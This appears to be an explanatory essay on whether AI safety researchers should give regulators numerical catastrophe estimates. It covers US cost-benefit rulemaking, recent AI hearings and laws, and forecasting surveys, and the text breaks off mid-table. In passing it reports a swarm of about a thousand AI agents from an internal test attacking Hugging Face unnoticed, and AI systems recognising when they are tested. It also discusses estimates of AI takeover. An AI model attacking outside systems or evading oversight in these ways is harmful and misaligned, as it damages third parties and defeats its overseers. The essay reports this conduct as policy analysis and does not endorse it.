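# Whether AI Safety Researchers Should Give Regulators Numerical Estimates of Catastrophe

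## What regulators ask about catastrophe, and four ways to answer

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause harm above a defined size within a defined period, for example that it will kill more than a million people before 2036. AI safety researchers study how AI systems could do serious damage and how to prevent it. Many of them informally share such estimates as p(doom), which usually means a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. By September 2026 the term had reached the general press. Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about p(doom) were rising after a warning from Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers.

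Officials now ask for these numbers too. They do so in different settings, and an answer that is useful in one may be of little use in another.

### Who asks

Legislators ask about catastrophe in public, as the New York City Council did on October 5, 2026, when it heard three former researchers from leading AI companies and questioned policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the council that on the current path humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI. Speaker Julie Menin asked the company staff to put a number on the worst case, and they could not, according to *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026).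 Shane Cahill of Meta replied that he did not have a precise quantifiable framework in front of him, and Menin called the failure to quantify the risk "troubling at best", according to BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*. The council was weighing ten AI bills at the time. An estimate mainly helps a legislator in that position decide whether the problem deserves a law at all, and a rough figure may be enough for that.

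An agency writing a rule needs something more exact. Since 1993, an executive order by President Clinton has required US federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, and the White House budget office oversees the work, according to Robinson, a researcher at Harvard's Center for Health Decision Science. The agency sets out the expected effects of the proposed rule and its alternatives in a document called an impact analysis. Agency staff want to know what would change if the rule took effect.

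A third kind of official reviews a single company's model, perhaps using a risk report in which the developer describes the dangers it sees and its safeguards. A probability covering all AI over ten years is of little use to this reviewer, who has to judge one system and its safeguards. The closest US arrangement, which covers models rather than risk reports, comes from an executive order of June 2, 2026 that lets the government review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch (Fortune, 2026). The resulting framework is voluntary. As of early August, the administration had not disclosed its contents, so it was unclear whether reviewers would ask for probabilities.

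### How an agency works out what a rule is worth

Cost-benefit analysis compares a rule's costs with its benefits, in money where possible. For a 2014 rule on rear-view cameras in cars, for example, the US Department of Transportation counted an average of 210 deaths and 15,000 injuries a year from backover crashes, in which a reversing vehicle hits someone behind it. It expected cameras to save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle on the road had one.

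The baseline is the 210 deaths expected without the rule. The benefit is the 58 to 69 deaths the rule would prevent, or about 28% to 33% of the baseline. An analyst who credited the rule with preventing all 210 deaths would overstate its benefit at least threefold. Even the estimate of 58 to 69 is generous, because the department included vehicles that already had cameras, and many carmakers were installing them because customers wanted them.

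Agencies compare lives with dollars by using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. An effect is monetised if an agency has valued it in this way, and unquantified if the agency lists it in the impact analysis without giving it a number.

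The think tank American Action Forum's *Regulation Review* lists annual costs of $924 million and annual benefits of $595 million for the camera rule, a shortfall of $329 million a year. The agency issued the rule anyway, citing other substantial benefits that it could not easily express in money, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

The arithmetic for an AI rule has the same shape, with probabilities in place of yearly deaths. Let *p*₀ be the baseline probability, the chance of the catastrophe if the agency does not adopt the rule. Let *p*₁ be the chance if it does, and *L* the loss in money should the catastrophe happen. Then:

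benefit of the rule = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

The difference *p*₀ − *p*₁ is the risk reduction. In a hypothetical example, one rule lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 20% to 19.9%, and another lowers the probability of an equally harmful catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The second rule is worth five times as much, although its baseline probability is a twentieth of the first's.

Turner's one in three is a baseline. The New York bills included a whistleblower incentive programme and a requirement for third-party validation, and that figure would not help a council member judge which would reduce the risk more. The baseline is still useful because it limits how much risk any rule can remove. If a researcher has grounds to think that a rule would remove a fixed share of the risk, say a tenth, then the rule's benefit grows in proportion to the baseline. But estimating that share requires a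 separate judgment, and probably a harder one, because it depends on how companies would respond to the rule.

Public testimony tends to leave that judgment out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, recommended to a US Senate subcommittee that the largest companies cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from around half to perhaps 10%. In his spoken statement (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he predicted that this would significantly slow the race to automate AI research, but he did not estimate how much it would reduce the chance of disaster.

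### Why catastrophes fit this procedure badly

The Department of Transportation could count people killed by reversing cars, but no AI catastrophe of the kind Turner and Coxon fear has happened, and the deaths that AI has caused so far are too few and too different in kind to extrapolate from. Kokotajlo told the senators about a "swarm" of roughly a thousand AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; the agents had come out of an internal OpenAI test, and the company took days to notice. Such an episode is evidence about how control over AI can fail, but an analyst cannot convert it into deaths per year. The probability has to come from judgment, at best through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists.

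In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Michael Livermore (2022) thinks methods are the smaller part of the problem, though he grants that they need repair. Agencies discount future harms, so at a discount rate of 5% a year, a trillion-dollar loss 500 years away counts for about $25 today. And if a catastrophe killed everyone, adding up the value of a statistical life for each person alive would leave out everyone who would otherwise have lived later.

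The larger obstacle, in Livermore's account, is that regulatory review starts only after an agency decides to propose a rule. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, then examines the agency's analysis and may ask for changes. If the agency proposes nothing, OIRA has no analysis to examine, so the decision not to act doesn't go through a cost-benefit test. The courts do little to correct this, because the law on rulemaking places its main procedural duties on agencies that act, and judges seldom force an idle agency to act.

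Livermore calls it a caricature to say, as some scholars would, that agencies regulate whenever they can and so need only a review that restrains them. Agencies face lawsuits, heavy demands for evidence and hostile politicians, which make inaction easier. They are especially prone to inaction on catastrophic risks. Authority over these risks is often scattered or missing, and in 2022 no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI. Most of the people at risk live abroad or are not yet born, so they can't vote. Small probabilities are also hard to take seriously over a term of office. A one-in-a-million yearly risk of an asteroid strike looks negligible, but it comes to about 5% over 50,000 years.

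Parts of this argument apply less well to AI in late 2026. Livermore considered most catastrophic risks unlikely within the next few decades, while some AI researchers now warn about the next few years. He also concedes that people overestimate some vivid and dreaded dangers, and AI has become a vivid one. The point about procedure applies better. Until an agency proposes an AI rule, there is no impact analysis that could include a researcher's estimate, so the estimate goes to hearings and newspapers.

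As a remedy, Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a government-wide search for catastrophic risks and for measures against them that would justify their cost. The precedent comes from the George W. Bush administration, when OIRA sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to act, including one that urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fats. Such a search would give a catastrophe estimate an official use before any rule existed. US practice has since moved in another direction. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* describes a requirement that in effect replaces the benefit-cost test for new rules with a narrower comparison of costs and cost savings, which has no obvious place for a lower risk of catastrophe.

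### Four forms of answer

A researcher who replies can do so in four ways. The sample sentences below all concern the same risk, and their figures are invented.

| Form | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Single probability | "Without a new rule, I put the chance that AI systems acting outside human control kill more than a million people before 2036 at 4%." |
| Range | "Without a new rule, I put the chance that AI systems acting outside human control kill more than a million people before 2036 at between 0.5% and 15%." |
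| Break-even threshold | "A rule costing $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance that AI systems acting outside human control kill more than a million people before 2036 by 0.1 percentage points." |
| Words | "AI systems acting outside human control could kill more than a million people before 2036, and present tests are too weak to rule it out." |

A single probability is the easiest answer to use in a calculation, but it invites false precision, which means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. Turner's "roughly" gives some protection against this, as long as people keep the word when they repeat the estimate.

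A range shows how unsure a researcher is if they explain what its ends mean. The ends might be the limits of one person's uncertainty or the lowest and highest answers from a group. Some public estimates give only one end. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, reported a lower bound that is consistent with both 11% and 90%.

The break-even threshold is the smallest risk reduction, or the smallest baseline probability, at which a rule's benefits equal its costs. In the sample, a million deaths valued at $10 million each amount to a loss of $10 trillion, and the rule costs a thousandth of that. The official then only has to judge whether the rule would lower the risk by at least one in a thousand. A witness cannot use this form to answer a question about AI in general, because it requires a particular rule with a known cost.

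A verbal answer can include the reasons for concern, which a bare percentage omits, but listeners may disagree about how much risk it implies. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. One reader might take that to mean 2% and another 30%. Coxon's "more likely than not" is also verbal, but it means a probability above 50%. Speaking to the Senate, Kokotajlo described the danger mostly through mechanisms, such as AI systems that recognise when someone is testing them. The only probability in the spoken statement, about 50% by the end of 2028, is for companies automating AI research, but a hurried listener could easily take it for the chance of catastrophe.

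Whichever form the answer takes, it has to specify the event. Turner's one in three is for a takeover, the "more than 10%" that CBS News reported is for the death of all humans, and Coxon spoke of a loss of control that "could" end in extinction. Because these outcomes differ, the two figures do not contradict each other.

### The risks of giving a number and of withholding one

A numerical estimate can do harm after a researcher shares it. People who have seen a figure tend to keep their later judgments close to it, even when they have reason not to, which psychologists call anchoring. A legislator who hears "one in three" may treat 10% as reassuring. Someone may also cite an estimate selectively, quoting the part that suits a case and leaving out its range, definition or conditions. Even without that motive, shortening an estimate can remove such details. Coxon's forecast to the council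 began with the condition "on the current path", but the Fortune headline over Gioino's report omits it. BKReader's headline mentions possible extinction but omits the probability.

Officials may also dismiss a figure as speculation. When Bill Gates warned that AI could lead to "a billion deaths", some US senators called it fear-mongering while others demanded regulation, according to Fox News' *GOP senators skeptical of Bill Gates’ ‘fearmongering’ AI warning* (2026). Gates's figure was a death toll, not a probability, but officials could respond to a researcher's percentage in the same way.

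Withholding the number also has drawbacks. A harm without one may be left out of an impact analysis, or appear only as a sentence beside columns of dollar figures. In a hearing, silence can look like evasion or ignorance, as the company representatives found in New York. Withholding a number also doesn't prevent people from dismissing the risk. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" less than a month before that hearing, and he didn't need a percentage to do so. The official still has to make a decision, and one who rejects a rule as too expensive has in effect judged that the risk reduction is too small to justify the cost, perhaps without help from people who know the evidence.

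## Find out what the regulator will do with the answer

When an official asks a researcher about catastrophe, the researcher should first find out how the official will use the answer. US agencies follow a set procedure when they write rules, and most of the steps require information other than the probability of catastrophe.

### The path of a figure through rulemaking

The agency's analysts are the first to need figures. When they draft the impact analysis, they choose which effects to state in dollars, which to state in other units, such as deaths or tons of pollution, and which to describe only in words. For an AI rule, they would most need an estimate of how much the rule reduces the risk.

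The draft then goes to OIRA, the White House office that reviews such analyses. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026), who both worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, describe an office of 40 to 60 people that also settles disputes between agencies. In February 2025 President Trump extended its review to independent agencies, which are outside the president's direct control. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, has warned agencies that it may return a rule if the analysis falls short. An agency that uses a researcher's probability must be ready to defend it to economists who may know little about AI.

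After this review the agency publishes its proposal and takes public comments. Anyone may submit an estimate then, and the agency can't simply ignore a serious one. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not reasonably answered comments on it. An agency has no duty to answer a remark made at a city council hearing or in a newspaper. A researcher who wants an agency to respond to a number should submit it in a written comment, with the reasoning behind it, while the comment period is open. The agency then revises the rule and sends the final version back to OIRA.

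Opponents can still sue. Judges then check whether the agency had legal authority and weighed the relevant factors, which often include costs and benefits, but they do not estimate the benefits themselves. Graham and Noe cite a 2023 case in which an appeals court struck down a rule requiring GPS tracking on fishing boats because its benefits were insignificant beside its costs. In 2026 a Texas court threw out a Federal Trade Commission rule on merger filings, partly because the commission had not adequately shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relation to the costs. Graham and Noe expect more such rulings. However, they advocate cost-benefit analysis, and most of their examples are rules that lost, so it is unclear how often courts uphold rules backed by thin analysis.

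Congress can also void a rule by resolution, and the agency may not then reissue it in substantially the same form without a new law. President Trump had signed 22 of these resolutions in his second term by February 4, 2026. Cost-benefit analysis has no formal role in this process, according to Graham and Noe, so Congress can void a rule whose benefits exceed its costs.

### What official guidance asks for when there is no figure

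OMB's instructions for impact analyses are in Circular A-4. The Biden administration revised it in 2023, but OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

Under the 2003 text, an agency should value effects in money where it can and otherwise give them in physical units. If it can do neither, it should describe the effects and explain why it has not quantified them. It should also list the unquantified effects in a summary table and mark the most important ones, considering their certainty, possible size and reversibility. If the choice depends on one of these effects, the agency should explain its reasoning, which may include the effect's likelihood and timing. The circular also suggests a break-even calculation.

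Rules with an economic effect above $1 billion a year face stricter requirements and need a formal analysis of probabilities. The circular lets agencies fill gaps in the data with expert judgment. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), economists at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, add in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that agencies should, where possible, report the whole probability distribution, with upper and lower bounds beside the central estimate.

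In principle, an agency could use either a researcher's range or a careful verbal account of likelihood, size and reversibility. A single percentage with no explanation would be the hardest to use. It is less clear how much weight the completed analysis would carry, because the administration now also applies the narrower comparison of costs and cost savings that the Cato Institute described.

### How often benefits go without a figure

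OMB concedes in the circular that cost-benefit analysis "can even be misleading" when agencies cannot express important effects in money. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) examines how often this problem arose in 45 analyses that EPA prepared between 2002 and 2015 for major final rules (mainly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million). In 36 of the 45 analyses (80%), EPA lacked the data to include in its figures at least one category of benefit that it called important, significant or substantial, or said might be so.

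Because the study relies on EPA's own descriptions, the researcher didn't have to guess the size of benefits nobody has measured. But an agency defending a rule has a reason to call the missing benefits important, so the true share of analyses with large gaps may be somewhat below 80%. The study also covers only EPA, which has a reputation for the best cost-benefit work in government, so other agencies may well leave out more.

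Federal agencies often issue major rules without fully quantifying their costs and benefits. *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) collected the major rules that federal agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. According to Sinden's summary, only two of 106 analyses fully quantified both costs and benefits, and 36 quantified no benefits at all. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that OMB reviewed 30 major rules in fiscal year 2023, excluding those that mainly transfer federal money, and found that 36.7% did not quantify either costs or benefits.

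Regulatory analyses put figures on costs more often than on benefits. The Regulatory Review also cites a study of education rules in which 71% of the analyses put a dollar value on costs and only 4% put one on benefits. This is partly because costs are easier to find out. A power company can ask a supplier what a filter costs, but there is no market price for avoiding memory loss.

Officials may give great weight to an effect they describe only in words, so these counts do not establish that agencies neglect what they leave unquantified. Finding out whether they do requires examining how officials made particular rules.

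### The mercury rule

In 2011 EPA limited emissions of mercury and other toxic substances from power plants, at an estimated cost of $9.6 billion a year. It valued the benefits of less mercury at about $5 million. Masur and Posner note that the ratio of this cost to the mercury benefits is 1,920 to 1.

The $5 million covered only the loss of IQ in children whose mothers had eaten recreationally caught fish from US waters while pregnant. According to Sinden, this left out nearly all the fish that pregnant women eat. EPA also gave no dollar value to other neurological damage, possible heart disease or harm to wildlife, though it discussed many of these effects at length and cited research on them.

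The analysis also included a much larger benefit, because the equipment that removes mercury also removes fine particles. EPA put the rule's total benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion a year, almost all from removing the particles. By those estimates the benefits far exceeded the costs, but only if an analyst counted effects that were not the rule's legal purpose.

The Supreme Court ruled against EPA in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). The law required the agency to regulate power plants' toxic emissions if doing so was "appropriate and necessary", and EPA had decided, without considering cost, that it was. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that it was not even rational to impose billions of dollars in costs "in return for a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". The Court did not decide whether the benefits of reducing particle pollution should count.

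EPA lost the mercury case because it had refused to consider cost when it decided to regulate, and a bigger benefit figure in a later document would not have fixed that. Masur and Posner therefore go further than the ruling when they call EPA's failure to put dollar figures on the other mercury benefits fatal to the rule. Still, Scalia compared the cost only with the few million dollars in benefits that EPA had monetised, and gave no weight to the memory loss and heart disease that EPA had described without a dollar figure.

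The rule stayed in force while EPA reconsidered. In 2016 the agency again found regulation appropriate, partly by comparing the cost with the power industry's revenues. In 2020, under President Trump, it withdrew that finding but kept the emission limits. Hubbell and Krupnick recount that EPA left out the particle benefits this time because it considered them ancillary, so it was again comparing billions in costs with a few million in benefits. In 2023, under President Biden, EPA restored the finding. These reversals had more to do with changes of president and choices about what to count than with any new measurement of mercury's effects.

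EPA made a similar change in 2017, when it proposed to repeal an Obama-era rule protecting wetlands. It moved benefits it had previously quantified into the unquantifiable category. Sinden reports that this cut the rule's estimated benefits by 85% to 90%, which left them smaller than its costs.

### The 2026 decision on fine particles and ozone

On January 12, 2026, EPA went further and stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two of the most studied air pollutants, ozone and fine particulate matter (particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which can cause early death). It made the change in a rule on combustion turbines, the gas-burning machines that drive many generators, published as *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026).

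*EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (Reilly, 2026) reports that when EPA proposed the rule in 2024, it estimated that reducing the two pollutants would bring up to $670 million in long-term health benefits. EPA gave no such estimate for the final rule. The final limits differ from the proposed ones, so the $670 million figure doesn't measure the benefits EPA left out, but it indicates that the health effects of such a rule can be large.

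EPA said its traditional approach had given the public "a false sense of precision" and more confidence than the science could support, especially now that emissions have fallen. It would still report emissions in tons. A spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*) that the agency can consider a health effect without monetising it. EPA promised to resume monetising health effects once its models meet "rigorous" standards, but gave no date.

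EPA treated industry's costs in much more detail. In the economic analysis for the rule, EPA (2026) put the added cost of pollution controls through 2032 at $15.5 million to $19.4 million in present value, depending on the discount rate. It also counted a saving, because the rule sets a looser limit for some large, efficient turbines that run part of the time, and these burn less fuel. EPA's yearly figures for the saving add up to between $21 million and $106 million.

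To get that saving, the agency assumed that companies would build two to four of these turbines every five years, run each at 15% of capacity over a 30-year life, and pay $3.43 per million British thermal units of gas. It called the number of turbines uncertain but still calculated a dollar figure. The same turbines release more nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles, but EPA reported that increase only in tons.

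Hubbell and Krupnick answered the agency's case in five parts.

| EPA's reason for dropping the figures | Hubbell and Krupnick's reply |
|---|---|
| Past analyses did not describe the uncertainty adequately. | EPA has reported confidence bounds for decades, and outside scientific panels have repeatedly supported its methods. |
| A single figure is inappropriate when the benefits are uncertain. | EPA's own guidelines call for a central estimate together with a range. |
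| EPA is not confident enough to put a money value on health. | Economists have studied the value of a statistical life for about five decades, and a recent international review drew on 277 studies. |
| Benefits are too uncertain where the air already meets national standards. | Those standards are policy choices, and the evidence points to harm below them. |
| A rule aimed at one pollutant should not take credit for reducing another. | An analysis should include all of a rule's effects, good and bad, whatever its target. |

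Hubbell led the EPA team that developed the agency's software for estimating these benefits, so the reply is partly a defence of his own work. But it is convincing on the charge of false precision. After the National Academies gave advice in 2002, EPA worked with OMB on an expert elicitation about how much fine particles raise death rates, and used the results in dozens of analyses. In some cases EPA had two good studies and no basis for saying which was more likely to be right, so it gave both estimates and advised readers not to average them.

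EPA has a point about low concentrations, where it had acknowledged growing uncertainty even before 2026, but it could have expressed that uncertainty with a wider range instead of leaving the estimate blank. It also didn't apply the same standard to costs. As Hubbell and Krupnick point out, the agency discussed the uncertainty in costs in six lines, without numbers.

The decision shows that an agency may discard an estimate even when the methods behind it are good. Estimates of deaths from fine particles rest on long-term health studies and decades of outside review, and EPA still removed them from an analysis. A probability of AI catastrophe has no comparable record of past cases, so an agency that did not want to use one could give the same reason as EPA, with more justification.

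### Rules that went ahead without the numbers

Some agencies have adopted expensive rules without a figure for the benefits. The US Department of Agriculture changed the nutrition standards for school lunches at an estimated cost of $3.189 billion. It didn't put a dollar value on the benefits because it could not estimate the effect on obesity and other health problems. The Department of Justice required prisons to do more to prevent rape, at an estimated cost of $468.5 million a year. It had a dollar value for each rape avoided but no estimate of how many the rule would prevent. Masur and Posner, who describe both cases, regard them as bad practice, but the cases also suggest that officials don't always treat a missing number as zero.

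Courts have sometimes let agencies regulate without putting a number on the benefits. In 2013 investment funds challenged a rule of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, that brought more of them under its oversight. They argued that the commission had not put a precise number on how much its data collection would help prevent a future financial crisis. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule, holding that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". A financial crisis is more like an AI catastrophe than a backover crash is, because it is rare, very damaging and hard to attribute to the absence of one rule.

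The same court has been less patient when an agency leaves out cost estimates. When the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule on mutual fund governance, it argued that it had no reliable basis for estimating how the funds would comply. According to The Regulatory Review, the court told it to do the best it could and "hazard a guess".

In a third case, in 2008, a different appeals court rejected a fuel economy rule because the agency had put no money value on lower greenhouse gas emissions. Estimates of that value varied widely, but the judges said it was "certainly not zero". Masur and Posner describe such rulings as rare. Still, the case suggests one practical use for a researcher's range, since an agency may find it harder to claim that nobody can produce an estimate if credible ones are already in the public record.

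Regulators also may not base their decisions on these figures. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told Axios that in recent years EPA had used monetised benefits mostly to win public and political support for its rules, and hardly at all to make decisions. He did not expect the 2026 change to alter the outcome of any rulemaking. This is the opinion of one practitioner, who now works at a law firm, but it fits the history of the mercury and wetlands rules. If regulators decide first and do the analysis afterwards, a researcher's number will mainly give one side an argument. Hubbell, who disagrees in part, told Axios that a range of monetary benefits helps EPA decide on the wider direction of its policies.

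A large benefit estimate can do little to protect a rule, as a recent dispute over soot (fine particles) shows. In 2024 EPA tightened the national standard, estimating net benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032 and compliance costs of $590 million. Under President Trump, the agency asked a federal appeals court to throw the standard out, arguing that its previous leaders had exceeded their authority and had unreasonably failed to consider the costs to business (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*). The court refused on June 26, 2026, leaving the standard in place for now. In August the US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, faulting EPA for not doing a thorough scientific review (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). The dispute has been much more about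 legal authority and procedure than about whether the benefit estimate is correct.

A researcher should ask an agency's staff early whether they are still choosing among options. If they are, an estimate of how much each option would lower the risk could affect the choice. If the agency has already decided, the estimate may still help defend the rule in public or in court, but it is unlikely to change what the rule requires.

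### The argument for a best guess

Masur and Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, think agencies should quantify even when they have little to go on. An agency that imposes $3 billion in costs to gain a benefit has already judged, at least implicitly, that the benefit is worth the money. If it leaves that judgment unstated, nobody can check whether the rule does more harm than good or is too weak. EPA, for instance, estimated that its plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants would have net benefits of $49 billion to $84 billion by 2030, but it left out many health and environmental effects. Counting them might have justified a stricter plan.

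Masur and Posner also suspect that agencies often plead ignorance because it is convenient. A regulator who publishes an estimate of a rule's benefits that is below its cost risks embarrassment and a lawsuit. Companies can attack even a favourable estimate with figures of their own. Masur and Posner conclude that in most of the cases they examined, the agency could have put a monetary value on at least some of what it left out.

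Masur and Posner propose that agency staff state a subjective probability based on what they know, and then correct it. The agency would have to set up a way to test its estimate after the rule takes effect, and revise the estimate when new studies appear. Different agencies would have to use consistent figures. Masur and Posner call the scheme loosely Bayesian, after the theorem for updating a probability as evidence comes in. They reject the view that a benefit without a number should count as zero. They also reject the proposal that regulators weigh costs and benefits without quantifying them, writing that they "do not understand what that could mean".

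Sinden draws almost the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. If the data for a full comparison are nearly always missing, agencies should rely on tests that need less information, such as what protects health or what industry can feasibly do. An AI regulator working this way might require every large developer to adopt the best safeguards that any of them has shown to be workable. It could do so without a catastrophe estimate, but it would still have to decide how much expense counts as feasible.

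The correction step is the weak point of Masur and Posner's scheme when it is applied to catastrophes. A school lunch rule produces evidence about children's health within a few years. If an AI rule takes effect and no catastrophe follows, the rule may have worked, or the danger may always have been small. An agency could test parts of its reasoning, such as whether outside audits find dangerous behaviour that developers had missed. The results would improve its estimate of what audits achieve, but would help it much less in judging whether the original 4% should have been 1% or 10%.

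The argument for giving regulators an estimate is strongest when an agency is considering a particular rule and must judge how much it would reduce risk, whether or not a researcher helps. The argument is much weaker for volunteering a probability of catastrophe when no rule is under discussion, because no decision yet depends on the number.

### AI laws that fix the harm in advance

A legislature can avoid part of the problem by writing the size of the harm into the law. Officials who apply the law must then judge whether a given system could cause harm on that scale, but they don't have to put a dollar value on deaths.

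California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Frontier models are trained with very large amounts of computing power. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The law sets no percentage at which a risk becomes material.

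Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They therefore need a researcher to judge the capabilities of one model. A p(doom) would be a poor substitute, since most incidents that could kill 51 people would not come close to causing extinction.

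By contrast, the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Officials would need evidence about that particular model and about the near future.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to requiring a numerical probability. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each serious risk they identify, including loss of control and cyberattacks. They may express the result as a range of percentages beside a range of damage in euros, as a verbal score such as "moderate", or as a grid that combines a verbal likelihood with a verbal impact.

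The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its estimate with criteria it set in advance, including tiers of risk defined by what a model can do. It has to leave a safety margin for error and report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. A researcher advising such a company could answer in numbers or in words, but the answer would have to concern one model, one kind of harm and the safeguards around that model.

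## Judge whether the available numbers can be defended

An agency has to defend any figure it uses, so a researcher needs to know where the published numbers come from and how well they withstand criticism before offering one. Most come from forecasting panels or surveys of specialists. A few groups have begun to calculate risk by modeling how a particular harm would unfold.

### What forecasters have predicted

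The best-known figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events such as elections. They made forecasts, argued over them and revised them, and could win money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call the tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, although they oppose using its results in policy.

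The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, another quarter gave 12% or more, and few participants changed their minds.

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions and finds that participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Over all the scored questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters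 did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. A researcher therefore can't use the forecasters' track records to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

The newest results come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys repeatedly. In May and June 2026, FRI asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, roughly 800 million people today, within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for an AI-related catastrophe on that scale under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the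 best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without assuming either the slow or the rapid scenario, the experts estimated 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute says the estimates differ roughly fivefold between the two scenarios. That fits 2050 and 2100, but the rapid estimate for 2030 is more than twelve times the slow one.

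Splitting the question this way helps an official because two people may agree about how dangerous powerful AI would be but disagree about when it will arrive. The evidence on arrival favours the lower row of the table. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

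FRI also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if it happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of 15% to 18% by that year. Unusually, the two groups nearly agree, and the threshold for deaths is close to the one in California's SB 53.

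Since September 2026, FRI has also published weekly catastrophe forecasts made by AI models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers do not yet know how far this skill carries over to unusual ones. As with the human panels' forecasts, there are no past AI catastrophes to check these forecasts against.

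### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Much higher figures appeared in June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries, in which participants answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answered again. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

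The study divided AI risk into 24 categories. Participants rated only the categories they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each category, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

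They did this twice. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030 for four of the categories the panel judged most severe:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
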